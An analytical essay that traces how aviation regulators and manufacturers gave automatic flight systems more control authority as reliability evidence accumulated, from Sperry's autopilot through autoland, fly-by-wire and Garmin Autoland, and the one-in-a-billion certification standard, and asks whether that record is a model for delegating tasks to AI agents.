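# Aviation certification and the delegation of control to automation, and whether the record applies to general-purpose AI

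## The claim about aviation and the terms it needs

Aircraft certification is the process a government regulator uses to decide whether an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service. As part of that decision, the regulator judges how much the automatic systems on board may do without a pilot approving each action. Giving a machine that kind of power is delegation, and people now delegate well outside aviation. Many delegate to general-purpose AI, meaning models that perform many tasks nobody specified in advance. These are chiefly large language models and the agents built on them, which are models that act through software tools, for example by editing files or issuing refunds. A general worry is that people hand machines higher-stakes decisions faster than the machines become reliable.

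Some measurements support this worry. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant questions that call for web browsing and file handling, and on 26 customer-service cases in which the agent can change bookings or pay refunds. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and made the tools fail on purpose. An agent that succeeds on a task with frequency p has a consistency score of (2p − 1)² on that task, so always succeeding or always failing scores 1, succeeding half the time scores 0, and succeeding four times in five scores 0.36. Over 24 months the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the open-ended questions. Among the improvements, agents'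 stated confidence matched their actual success more closely, and they broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for these findings.

It is harder to establish whether people delegate before that reliability justifies it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it, so human oversight becomes less effective as people rely on it. Theirs is a position paper that draws on older research into automation, and the evidence from actual use is mixed. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on a study by the AI company Anthropic, experienced users of the company's coding agent more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. The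 top users let it run for more than forty minutes. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), teams that run agents at work named reliability as their main obstacle and responded by deliberately limiting autonomy, for instance by letting an agent read data but not change it.

The opposing view, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, goes further and holds that safety already puts very strong limits on how fast AI is adopted in high-consequence tasks, often through regulation. One of the essay's examples fits this claim poorly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This shows why caution is sensible, but the tool was already in use and sending alerts to doctors.

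Aviation is the usual counterexample to the worry. The claim is that designers and regulators gradually gave automatic systems more control of aircraft, and only as evidence of reliability accumulated. According to a column on self-driving cars in Communications of the ACM, fly-by-wire flight controls, which put computers between the pilot and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, have not caused any deaths in over a quarter of a century of operation worldwide. Levy and Perl (2026) make a similar claim about software in *Bounding the Black Box*, writing that investigators have attributed no recorded commercial crash to a failure of programs certified under DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software. The comparison entered policy debate in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to model AI regulation on agencies like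 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A columnist replied in the Los Angeles Times (*Of course the government should regulate AI*, 2026) that AI companies welcome only the regulation they have designed.

The claim about delegation concerns what people knew when they gave a machine more control, so the two safety records, which describe only outcomes, cannot settle it. A clean record may be partly due to luck or to crews who rescued the aircraft. The wording of the records also leaves out some accidents, because a program that correctly follows a mistaken specification has not failed as software, even if the aircraft crashes. Checking the claim about delegation requires knowing what the machines do and who is supposed to know what about them.

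### Four automatic systems and how much they can do

According to the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), designers automate particular tasks, and each task needs its own requirements, so the term "autonomous aircraft" is too broad for setting them. Asking how automated an aircraft is as a whole therefore makes little sense. Four systems matter most.

An autopilot moves the controls to hold a height, heading or speed the pilot has chosen, or to follow a programmed route. The pilot watches it and can disconnect it and fly by hand.

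Automatic landing extends the autopilot down to the runway. The system follows radio signals from the ground, raises the nose just before touchdown and lands the aircraft, even in fog too thick for the crew to see where they are. The pilot can still disconnect it, but that is little help when the pilot cannot see and has only a few seconds left. According to Communications of the ACM, engineers therefore had to build landing computers for the large jets of the early 1970s that no single failure could disable, though the computers had to work only for the several minutes of approach and landing.

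In older aircraft, cables, rods and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers interpret those movements, work out what the surfaces should do and command them electrically. They do this for the whole flight, even when the autopilot is off and the pilot is flying by hand. NASA funded early fly-by-wire research because a slightly unstable aircraft can burn less fuel. Such an aircraft needs a computer to stay steady, so nobody can switch the computer off and keep flying.

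Envelope protection is software that limits what the pilot can command. It keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it flies safely. For example, it can cap the angle at which the wing meets the air so that the wing does not lose lift. The software's limits can therefore override the pilot's decisions. Manufacturers have disagreed about how much control to give the software. According to Communications of the ACM, Airbus has favoured fully automated functions, while Boeing has, for most of its history, favoured relying on the pilot to deal with emergencies.

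These systems differ in control authority, which is how far, how fast and how often a system can move the controls, and whether the crew can override it. Each of these affects how dangerous a malfunction is. For example, a function that can move a control surface slightly, and only once, may be a nuisance when it misfires, but it may be lethal if it can repeat the movement every few seconds.

The FAA classifies automated tasks by the pilot's remaining role. Assistive automation helps while the pilot performs the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but it may not handle all conditions, and the pilot performs the task when it can't. Autonomous automation also needs no monitoring, but it leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so the automation must work properly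 in every possible operating condition. The category strongly affects how reliable the FAA expects the system to be. An ordinary autopilot is supervised automation. Fly-by-wire is close to autonomous for one narrow task, translating stick movements into control surface movements.

### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer designs the aircraft, decides what role the pilot will have, and must show that the design meets the rules. The regulator examines the evidence. The US regulator, the FAA, oversees design, production and airworthiness, and holds large passenger aircraft to a dedicated part of the federal regulations, Part 25 (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). Aircraft may not enter service until the FAA has approved their design by issuing a type certificate. If a danger comes to light afterwards, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect,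 change, restrict or ground aircraft already flying.

The airline trains its crews, writes their procedures and keeps each aircraft in line with the approved design. The pilot is responsible for each flight, including whatever the designers did not foresee. The FAA notes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the limits the manufacturer and the regulator had in mind, and that the pilot then has to manage with the capabilities available.

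Accident investigators are separate from all of these. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them. Hassan Shahidi of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation explained in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that, under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for civil aviation, investigations are meant to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. Aviation likewise separates the reporting of lesser incidents from liability, which *Beyond Training* (2026) singles out as a lesson for AI rules. Pilots and mechanics who fear punishment for a report have a motive to keep quiet, and the regulator then loses the early warning.

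Aviation people also use "delegation" for regulators handing over some of their own work. In the United States, the FAA can authorise a manufacturer's own employees, known as company designees, to make certification findings on its behalf through an Organization Designation Authorization. Appointing designees changes who examines the evidence about a machine, not how much control the machine has over an aircraft. A regulator could use designees freely while tightly restricting automatic systems, or do the reverse. It is clearer to call the regulator's practice "the use of company designees" and keep "delegation" for control that people hand to a machine.

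The two practices are connected in one respect, because a system's reliability counts as validated only if someone other than the designer can check the evidence for it, and a designee is on the designer's payroll. MCAS, the 737 MAX software function that automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer nose-down, was classified as not critical to safety, and an article in Communications of the ACM blames self-certification for that classification.

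### What would confirm the claim, and what would refute it

Delegation is in step with the evidence if each increase in the automation's control authority came after evidence suited to the harm a failure could cause, and if people reduced that authority when later evidence counted against it.

"Suited to the harm" means that the standard rises with the stakes. For the worst failures of a flight control system, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the FAA told NASA in 1974 that it had accepted a predicted probability of one in a billion per hour of flight. According to Communications of the ACM, that is 100 to 1,000 times lower than the failure rate of highly trained pilots, so the standard was much stricter than "better than a human". The FAA accepted analysis of the design as proof, so much of the evidence was a prediction, whereas in the popular version of the claim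 trust follows a long record of good behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues want a similar scale for AI agents. They argue that an agent that succeeds on nine tasks in ten and fails unpredictably on the tenth may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output but unacceptable when it works alone.

The word "after" also needs care, because authority and evidence could have increased together for separate reasons, such as the price of computers or the resistance of pilots. Aviation is a counterexample to the worry only if authority was held back partly because evidence was lacking. The most informative cases are therefore those in which engineers had a working system and regulators still limited what it could do until somebody had shown how it failed.

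People tend to forget that the test also requires reducing an automated system's authority when the evidence turns against it. This agrees with *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which describes delegation as involving risk assessment, matching the task to the delegate's capability, and continuously monitoring performance to adjust the arrangement. In aviation, the adjustment can mean placing a new limit on a function, changing the software or grounding a fleet.

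It would count against the claim if a system's authority grew during development while the safety assessment still described the version with less authority. It would also count against the claim if a safety case depended on pilots reacting within a certain time and nobody had tested whether they do, or if reports of malfunction reached the manufacturer or the regulator and the system kept its full authority until more people died. A crash alone would not be enough, because even a system that meets a very strict safety target will eventually fail. A long run without crashes would not confirm the claim either, for the reasons already given. One has to judge each decision by what people knew or could have found out at the time.

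A single breach would refute the claim that aviation always kept to the rule. A weaker but more interesting claim is that the industry generally kept to it, and that its institutions noticed breaches and corrected them. For this claim, the speed of the correction matters as much as the breach, and so does whether the correction changed the procedure that allowed the breach.

Six kinds of evidence bear on the question, but none can answer it alone. The historical record shows whether the evidence for automation came before regulators gave it authority, but rarely why a regulator waited. Certification rules show what the authorities required on paper. Reliability theory gives an upper limit on what testing could have proved before an aircraft entered service. Fleet data and incident reports show what happened afterwards, which matters because no process before deployment will discover every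 failure, as *Scaling Autonomy* says in Aerospace America. But automation improved alongside engines, radar and training, so its share of the gain in safety is hard to isolate. Studies of pilots test whether they can still catch the automation's errors, as they are expected to. The investigations of the 737 MAX give the most detailed view of how a manufacturer and a regulator reached their decisions, but investigators opened them because two aircraft had crashed, so they cannot show how often the same process went right.

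## How automatic systems gained control of aircraft, step by step

The first autopilots did little more than keep the wings level. A century later, some small aircraft have a system that can choose an airport and land there when nobody on board is able to fly. Each step changed what the automation could do and what the crew could fall back on if it failed.

### Early autopilots

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands in the air, while his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. Sperry's device contained a spinning gyroscope, which keeps its orientation when the aircraft tilts. The device used the difference between the gyroscope's orientation and the aircraft's to move the controls until the aircraft was level again. The demonstration was most of the evidence for the device, and nobody could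 require more because the United States did not start certifying aircraft designs until the late 1920s.

By 1933 airliners carried gyroscopic autopilots. That year Wiley Post flew alone around the world with a Sperry autopilot that let him rest, though he had to land more than once to have it repaired. Pilots could tolerate such an unreliable device because it could do little harm. If it failed at cruising height, they had time to notice and take over.

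Automatic control left little margin for error near the ground. According to Mentour Pilot, an aviation website, a US Army Fokker landed fully automatically in the 1930s and its crew won the 1937 Mackay Trophy, but the Army did not pursue the idea. United Air Lines tried connecting a "robot pilot" to a radio landing beam. Time reported that others had tried many methods for landing in fog, but none had been good enough for commercial use. For years afterwards, no autopilot was approved for use below 200 feet.

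### Automatic landing

Britain had a strong reason to solve the problem, because winter fog could close Heathrow for days. The government formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946, and its engineers soon concluded that a fully automatic system was more promising than better instruments for the pilot. *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945) described this as a long-term approach that would not affect the facilities available over the next few years, and airlines waited about twenty years for such a system.

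The existing radio aid, the Instrument Landing System (ILS), sends out one beam that marks the line of the runway and another that marks the descent path. In the 1940s it was too imprecise to guide aircraft through the last 200 feet of the descent. BLEU used ILS for the approach and added two devices for the landing. A pair of cables about a mile long, one along each side of the runway, gave off a signal that guided the aircraft to the centre line. A radio altimeter measured height to within 2 feet, so the autopilot could time the flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The autopilot then lined the wheels up with the runway, and another unit closed the throttles.

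BLEU first demonstrated its complete automatic landing system in July 1950, on a small de Havilland Devon. By October 1958 it had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. In *The development of Automatic Landing*, Easson describes flying in many of the trials as a technologist at the unit, including early ones in which the aircraft landed nose wheel first.

*Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959) reported that the system landed much more accurately than pilots did by hand in good visibility. Charnley ran BLEU and had reason to promote the system, but he named safety and reliability as the outstanding problem for civil use. The trial system had only one channel, meaning one chain of sensors, computing units and motors. If a part failed, nothing could take over, and a pilot in thick fog might not notice the failure in time.

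#### The reliability target

Britain's Air Registration Board, which then judged whether aircraft designs were safe, turned this worry into a numerical limit. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) lists a paper that Howard and Bishop wrote for one of the Board's committees in March 1960 on how reliable the equipment would have to be. The Board issued its working requirements in November 1961. It started from the record of landings flown by hand, roughly one fatal accident per million. It wanted automatic landing to be about ten times safer, so that automation would add little to the existing risk, which gave a limit of about one fatal failure in ten million landings. This was demanding because pilots had set their record mostly in weather fit for landing, and the machine would have to beat it in fog.

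A single channel could not meet the limit. If, for illustration, a channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the landing depends on it for the final minute, the chance of a failure in that minute is about 1 in 60,000, more than 150 times the limit. With three channels, any two of which can outvote the third, the system fails only if two channels fail in the same minute. The chance of that is about 3 × (1/60,000)², or 1 in 1.2 billion.

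This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. A faulty part shared by all three would disable them together, however reliable each is. British European Airways (BEA) ordered automatic landing for its new jet, the Trident, and according to Easson the Trident's three channels had no common elements. A former BEA fitter, replying to Easson's account, remembers that even the electrical generators had to be fully separate. With voting, small harmless differences between channels made the system disconnect when nothing was wrong. Engineers fixed this by allowing some slack in the switches that compared the channels.

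Nobody could make enough landings to check the target directly. In December 1962 the Minister of Aviation told the British Parliament that there had been over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962), but the Board would tolerate only one fatal failure in a thousand times that many. Engineers therefore used flight trials to show how closely the touchdown points clustered when everything worked, and analysed possible faults to show how rarely the equipment should fail.

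#### The Trident and the visibility categories

The wait annoyed some observers. In 1963, Stewart complained in *Fog Landings for Airliners* that a trial aircraft had landed itself at London Airport on a day when fog and snow had stopped the airlines.

On 10 June 1965, a Trident from Paris made the first automatic landing in passenger service, at Heathrow. The landing was only partly automatic. According to *Ear-to-ground* (1966), a journal's summary of the Air Registration Board's annual report, the approval of 3 June covered the "autoflare" system, in which the autopilot controlled the aircraft's pitch down to touchdown while a pilot kept the wings level and steered. The crew already had the runway in sight and could disconnect the autopilot at the first sign of a deviation. BEA then gave the system control of the throttles and let it steer for longer as the instrument landing system's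 radio beams improved, until the aircraft was landing itself. This let the airline gain experience on passenger flights while the crew could still see well enough to correct a mistake.

Permission to land in fog came later. In 1965 the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted visibility categories based on the Board's 1961 paper. Each category sets a decision height, at which the pilot must climb away unless they can see enough to land, and a minimum visibility along the runway. Category I allowed an approach down to 200 feet with about 800 metres of visibility, and Category II allowed 100 feet with 400 metres. Category III covered everything below that, with subdivisions at 200 metres, 50 metres and zero.

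An airliner on final approach descends about 12 feet every second, so a pilot who first sees the runway at 200 feet has roughly 16 seconds to correct a problem, and one who first sees it at 100 feet has about eight. Even if the autopilot did exactly the same thing in both cases, each lower landing category gave it more control authority, because the crew had less time to override it.

Regulators accordingly added requirements for landing in low visibility. Brown and Gurney's *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* describes a general international view that landing with less than 400 metres of visibility required a "fail-operational" system, which completes the landing after a failure. A "fail-passive" system instead disconnects without destabilising the aircraft and leaves the pilot to land. US guidance from 1971 also asked that about 95% of touchdowns fall within a 1,500-foot stretch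 of runway and within 27 feet of its centre line. Later FAA guidance expects the airline to qualify as well, by completing about 100 successful landings with the system in better weather before relying on it in Category III fog. The airport needs a more accurate guidance beam and must keep taxiing aircraft out of the way, because they can reflect the signal.

The Trident received its Category II certificate in February 1968 and the first part of Category III in May 1972. Landings in still thicker fog followed in 1975, a quarter of a century after the Devon demonstration. By 1980 the fleet had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service.

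The VC10, a long-range jet flown by Britain's other state airline, BOAC, shows how this process could stall. Its system made about 3,500 automatic landings before BOAC cut back its use in 1974 for economic reasons, and it never reached Category III. According to one reply to Easson, managers pressed crews to use the system to build up the record needed for lower minima, but the crews resisted because they wanted to practise landing by hand and did not trust the system. This is one person's memory, but it points to a real difficulty, since pilots must be willing to use a system before it has the service record that would justify their trust.

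### Fly-by-wire

Fly-by-wire was a larger step than automatic landing, because the computers work for the whole flight. NASA tested a digital version on an F-8 Crusader, a Navy fighter from which engineers had removed the mechanical links between the stick and the control surfaces. It first flew in May 1972 with a spare computer from the Apollo Moon programme, a type that had already flown in space. If the computer failed, the pilot could switch to simpler analogue electronics. From 1976 the aircraft flew with three digital computers, and by 1985 it had made about 210 flights. The trials also exposed a hazard that could occur without any equipment failure. In 1978, with a small deliberate delay between the stick and the control surfaces, the F-8 began to pitch up and down close to the runway because the pilot's corrections kept arriving late.

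Airliners moved towards the same design separately. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, carried the pilot's commands as analogue electrical signals, with mechanical controls as a backup. The Airbus A310 of 1983 used digital computers for some wing surfaces but not for its main flight controls. Airbus also tried the new controls on a modified A300. In 1988 the A320 became the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire for its main flight controls. Its test aircraft flew for roughly 1,200 hours in the year before certification.

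The A320's designers worried most about a mistake that would disable every computer at once, which extra copies of the same computer cannot prevent. The aircraft therefore uses two types of computer, built by different suppliers around different processors. Two of one type normally handle the elevators and ailerons, while three of the other handle the spoilers (panels on top of the wing) and can take over the elevators. Each computer contains a command unit and a monitoring unit, and separate teams wrote the programs for the two units. If the units disagree, the computer drops out and another takes over. The designers could argue that such different programs were unlikely to fail together, but they could not measure the probability.

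#### What the A320's computers give back

Airbus calls the rules by which the computers interpret the pilot's stick "control laws". In normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight), and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers work out how to move the control surfaces and adjust the trim. They also override commands that would take the aircraft past certain limits. With the flaps in, they keep the load factor between −1 and +2.5. They stop the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, limit how far the nose can rise or fall, and prevent the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls, however hard the pilot pulls.

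Certain combinations of failures, including the loss of several computers or of reliable airspeed data, put the aircraft into **alternate law**. The aircraft keeps its load factor limit but loses its limits on bank and nose angle. Stall protection becomes a nose-down correction that the pilot can override, so the pilot can stall the aircraft. Moving the stick sideways controls the ailerons and spoilers directly.

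If the aircraft is in alternate law, it normally changes to **direct law** when the crew lowers the landing gear. The elevators then move in proportion to the stick, all the protections are gone and the pilot must trim by hand. If every computer fails, the crew can still use the rudder pedals and a hand wheel that moves the horizontal tail, both through mechanical links. This **mechanical backup** is meant to keep the aircraft steady while the crew tries to restore a computer.

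The pilot regains authority in stages, usually when something has already gone wrong, and has to know which protections remain. The safety argument for the computers dealt less with whether crews would keep track of these changes. The Congressional Research Service report *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) notes that investigators and others have cited automation and complexity as contributing factors in several major airline accidents.

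#### The Boeing 777

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with a different solution to the same problem. It has three main flight computers, each containing three processors of different makes, so a fault in one processor design should not disable them all. Boeing first planned to have separate teams write different programs, but settled on one program, translated for each make of processor by a different compiler. Engineers could then concentrate on checking one program, but a mistake in it would reach all nine processors. If the main computers fail, simpler electronics pass the pilot's commands straight to the control surfaces. As a last resort, the pilot can use cables that move the horizontal tail and a pair of spoilers.

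Boeing preferred to rely on the pilot, so it also gave the computers softer limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the 777's control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can continue the turn. The crew can also disconnect the main computers. Boeing had seven years of A320 service to learn from when it made these choices.

### Garmin's emergency Autoland

All these systems are designed for flights with a competent pilot on board. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Emergency Autoland for emergencies in which nobody on board can fly. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, it was inspired by a 1999 Learjet crash that killed six people after the cabin lost pressure and the pilots stopped responding. A passenger can start the system by pressing one button, and it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport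 based on runway length, wind and rain, flies there while broadcasting its position, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

Garmin began test flights in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016 and received certification in 2020. Phil Straub, an executive vice president at Garmin, told The Air Current that the one-in-a-billion standard for airliners would have put the system out of reach of most small aircraft. Garmin argued for a lower standard because a flight without a working pilot is unlikely to end well, and the FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements the regulators relaxed.

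The argument is sound within its limits. As an invented example, if 95 in 100 flights with an incapacitated pilot would end fatally and the system fails once in 100 uses, using it would save nearly everyone who would have died. But if two healthy pilots could land safely 999 times in 1,000, using the system instead would make the flight ten times more dangerous. The case for the lower standard therefore depends heavily on the pilots being unable to fly.

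The first reported use in a real emergency did not meet that condition. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet in Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The operator said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious throughout. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that they chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it because of the complex flying conditions.

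The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although a pilot in command may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The Air Current found that the manual omits things a supervising pilot would want to know, such as that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could speak only on the emergency frequency. Garmin had focused on keeping frightened passengers away from the controls and had spent less time on what a conscious pilot might need. Use of the system is growing, and King Air Magazine counts more than 1,700 aircraft in service with it.

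### The steps compared

| Step | What the system could now do | Evidence beforehand | Fallback | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopic autopilots on airliners, 1933 | Hold the aircraft level and on course | Demonstrations and record flights | Pilot switches off and flies by hand | 19 years from Sperry's demonstration |
| Automatic landing on Vulcan bombers, 1961 | Land the aircraft on a single channel | Over 2,000 trial landings by 1958, then trials on the Vulcan | Pilot, if able to see | 11 years from the Devon demonstration |
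| Trident autoflare, 1965 | Raise the nose and touch down while a pilot steers | Over 10,000 BLEU landings and a failure-rate target | Pilots who can see the runway | 15 years from the Devon demonstration |
| Trident in Category III fog, 1972–75 | Land with little or no outside view | Seven years of passenger service and fault analysis | Remaining channels | 7 to 10 years from autoflare |
| NASA's F-8, 1972 | Carry the pilot's commands digitally | Apollo computer's record and ground simulation | Analogue electronics | 13 years of trials |
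| Airbus A320, 1988 | Interpret commands and refuse some | Concorde, A310, trials on an A300 and about 1,200 test hours | Other computers, simpler laws, mechanical backup | 16 years from the F-8's first digital flight |
| Boeing 777, 1995 | Interpret commands and resist some | Ground tests, test flights and seven years of A320 service | Simpler electronics and some cables | 7 years from the A320 |
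| Garmin Autoland, 2020 | Choose an airport and land without a pilot | Six years of flight tests and fault analysis | None, if nobody can fly | 9 years from the decision to combine existing parts |

### Where authority came before the evidence

British automatic landing is the best case for the claim. By 1958 engineers had a working system that was more accurate than pilots, but the Air Registration Board did not let it land passengers in thick fog until its makers had dealt with the ways it could fail. Caution was only one reason for the delay. Until the early 1960s, ILS beams were too poor at most airports, and few airports had room for BLEU's cables. The equipment was also expensive. The former BEA fitter remembers gyroscopes that cost £3,000 each, about the price of a small house. BEA paid because fog kept disrupting its business, while BOAC lost interest because its crews seldom met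 fog.

The Royal Air Force accepted less evidence. It put automatic landing into service on the Vulcan in 1961, when, by Easson's account, the system still had no redundancy against equipment failure. The Vulcan carried Britain's nuclear weapons and had to fly in any weather, so the military had more to lose by waiting. One visitor to a Vulcan squadron years later recalled a pilot who did not know what the automatic landing switches were for, which suggests that crews made little use of the system.

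American practice was also ahead of the written rules. *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965) describes equipment for regular low-visibility landings that the FAA had already certified, but until 1970 the federal rules for large aircraft covered only single failures of control systems, not two parts failing together. Mayes explained in *Autolanding and Safety* (1968) that Britain's blind-landing requirements were still technical notes and drafts because the Board was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. These delays count against the idea that rules always came first, but hardly against the idea that evidence did, since the Board had set a numerical target before passenger use.

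The aviation magazine Airways blames hard automatic landings for fatigue in the wing structure of many Tridents, which was not discovered until the 1970s. If that is right, years of trials that measured where the wheels touched down missed slow damage that only heavy airline use could reveal.

The A320 is the hardest step to reconcile with the popular version of the claim. No airline had operated an aircraft whose software could block the pilot's commands, so that power had no service record. Airbus offered analysis, partial precedents and a short test programme, and kept a mechanical fallback. This was serious evidence about computer failures, but weaker evidence about how crews would work with the automation around those computers. The Air Current gives a pilot's failure to change an autopilot mode as the likely cause of the 1992 crash of an Air Inter A320, which killed 87 people.

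The long gaps between steps came largely from the high cost of new aircraft, which leads manufacturers to replace types slowly, rather than from caution. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, observes that aircraft generations are 10 or 20 years apart, and that this slow pace gives the standards time to catch up. The gaps also gave evidence time to accumulate, but a regulator would have had to work much harder to obtain the same delay in an industry that replaced its products faster.

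In Garmin's case, cost became a reason to ask for less evidence, the reverse of its usual effect. The company and the regulators openly explained why, and a system meant for everyday use does not get the same concession. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of a normal flight, told The Air Current that it is designing to the full requirements. Regulators have also been slow to take a healthy pilot out of the airliner cockpit, and a study for the European regulator concluded in 2025 that flying the cruise with one pilot at the controls could not yet match the safety of two. But only an instruction in the flight manual kept Garmin's system within the conditions that justified the lower standard, and the King Air's pilots, perhaps for good reasons, set that instruction aside in the first real emergency.

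## What certification rules demand before a system may act alone

The one-in-a-billion standard that Garmin asked regulators to relax comes from one section of the US rules for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, and the FAA's accompanying guidance. The European Union has a largely harmonised counterpart, CS 25.1309. The section covers almost every system on board, from cabin lights to flight computers, and treats automation like any other equipment. What a manufacturer must show depends on how much harm the system could do if it went wrong. A system with more control authority can usually do more harm, so it usually needs stronger evidence.

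### Severity and allowed probability

Engineers list the ways each function can fail, called failure conditions, and grade each condition by its worst credible effect. The grade determines how often the condition may occur. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance on the section. A probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour means once in 100,000 hours, 10⁻⁷ once in 10 million, and 10⁻⁹ once in a billion.

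| Class | Worst effect | Expected frequency | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Several times across a fleet | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times across all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
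| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

The rules set no probability limit for failures that do not affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, and the FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor failures, the next category up.

Manufacturers normally average the risk over a flight of typical length. For a function that matters only in one phase, such as automatic landing, the limit applies to each flight instead, because averaging over hours of uneventful cruising would make the risk look smaller. Manufacturers must also assume that the aircraft will meet the conditions the function was designed for, so the maker of a system for landing in thick fog cannot lower its risk estimate because fog is rare.

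A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that it would happen only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA wants designers to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. It also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. It makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for the exception.

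The section is law, but the numerical limits are only guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show compliance. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make a condition acceptable to the FAA if experience shows that the condition does occur.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that aircraft had about one severe accident per million flight hours and that about a tenth of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted the combined risk from all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures to stay below one in 10 million hours. Checking this meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

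10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 1/10 from systems ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The Air Registration Board had reasoned similarly about automatic landing in 1961, starting from the record of pilots landing by hand. The FAA told NASA in 1974 that it accepted predictions of one in a billion, and it wrote that figure into its guidance in 1982.

Rushby gives another derivation, based on fleet size. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would have about one catastrophe in its lifetime, on average. But manufacturers now build some types in the thousands, and airlines fly them more intensively and for longer. For illustration, 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would accumulate 375 million hours.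 If all 100 conditions were at the limit, that fleet would have nearly 40 catastrophes on average.

The assumption of 100 conditions is also crude. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, all at the limit, would have severe accidents from its systems alone as often as the aircraft of the 1960s had them from all causes. The FAA does not treat 10⁻⁹ as a target for the accident rate. It has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it, and to the ban on single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service, and that record now supports the number more than the original arithmetic does.

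### What the FAA changed in 2024

The FAA amended the criteria in 25.1309, which dated from 1970, in August 2024. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA notice that announced the change, mainly addresses latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. For example, a backup valve can stick months before anyone needs it, and after that the aircraft may be one more failure away from an accident. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules did not stop it from certifying such a design.

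Manufacturers must now eliminate these failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can stay hidden. Stricter limits apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed one in 1,000, and if it is present, the chance of the other failure must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

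The FAA also applied the same criteria to more of the aircraft's systems, because modern systems share computers and data, so separate rules could leave a hazard uncovered. Manufacturers must now consider how a system's failure affects the loads on the aircraft's structure, and must require airlines to carry out the inspections that their safety assessments depend on. The notice also made "hazardous" a formal class in the US rules, as it already was in Europe. Canada's regulator wanted any failure that could kill someone to count as catastrophic, but the FAA refused because this departed from its own long practice and the European definition. The FAA classes a failure as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, meaning two or more, so a failure that would kill one passenger can still be hazardous, with a probability limit 100 times looser.

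An advisory group had recommended common criteria in 2010. Europe adopted them in January 2020, more than four years before the United States. The US delay had less effect than one might expect, because manufacturers seeking European approval for a new type already had to meet the European version. For more than 20 years, the FAA had also used special conditions, which are rules written for a particular novel design, to cover flight control systems that affect structural loads. Practice was therefore ahead of the general rule, as it had been with the Boeing 707's automatic landing equipment.

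### Hazard assessments and fault trees

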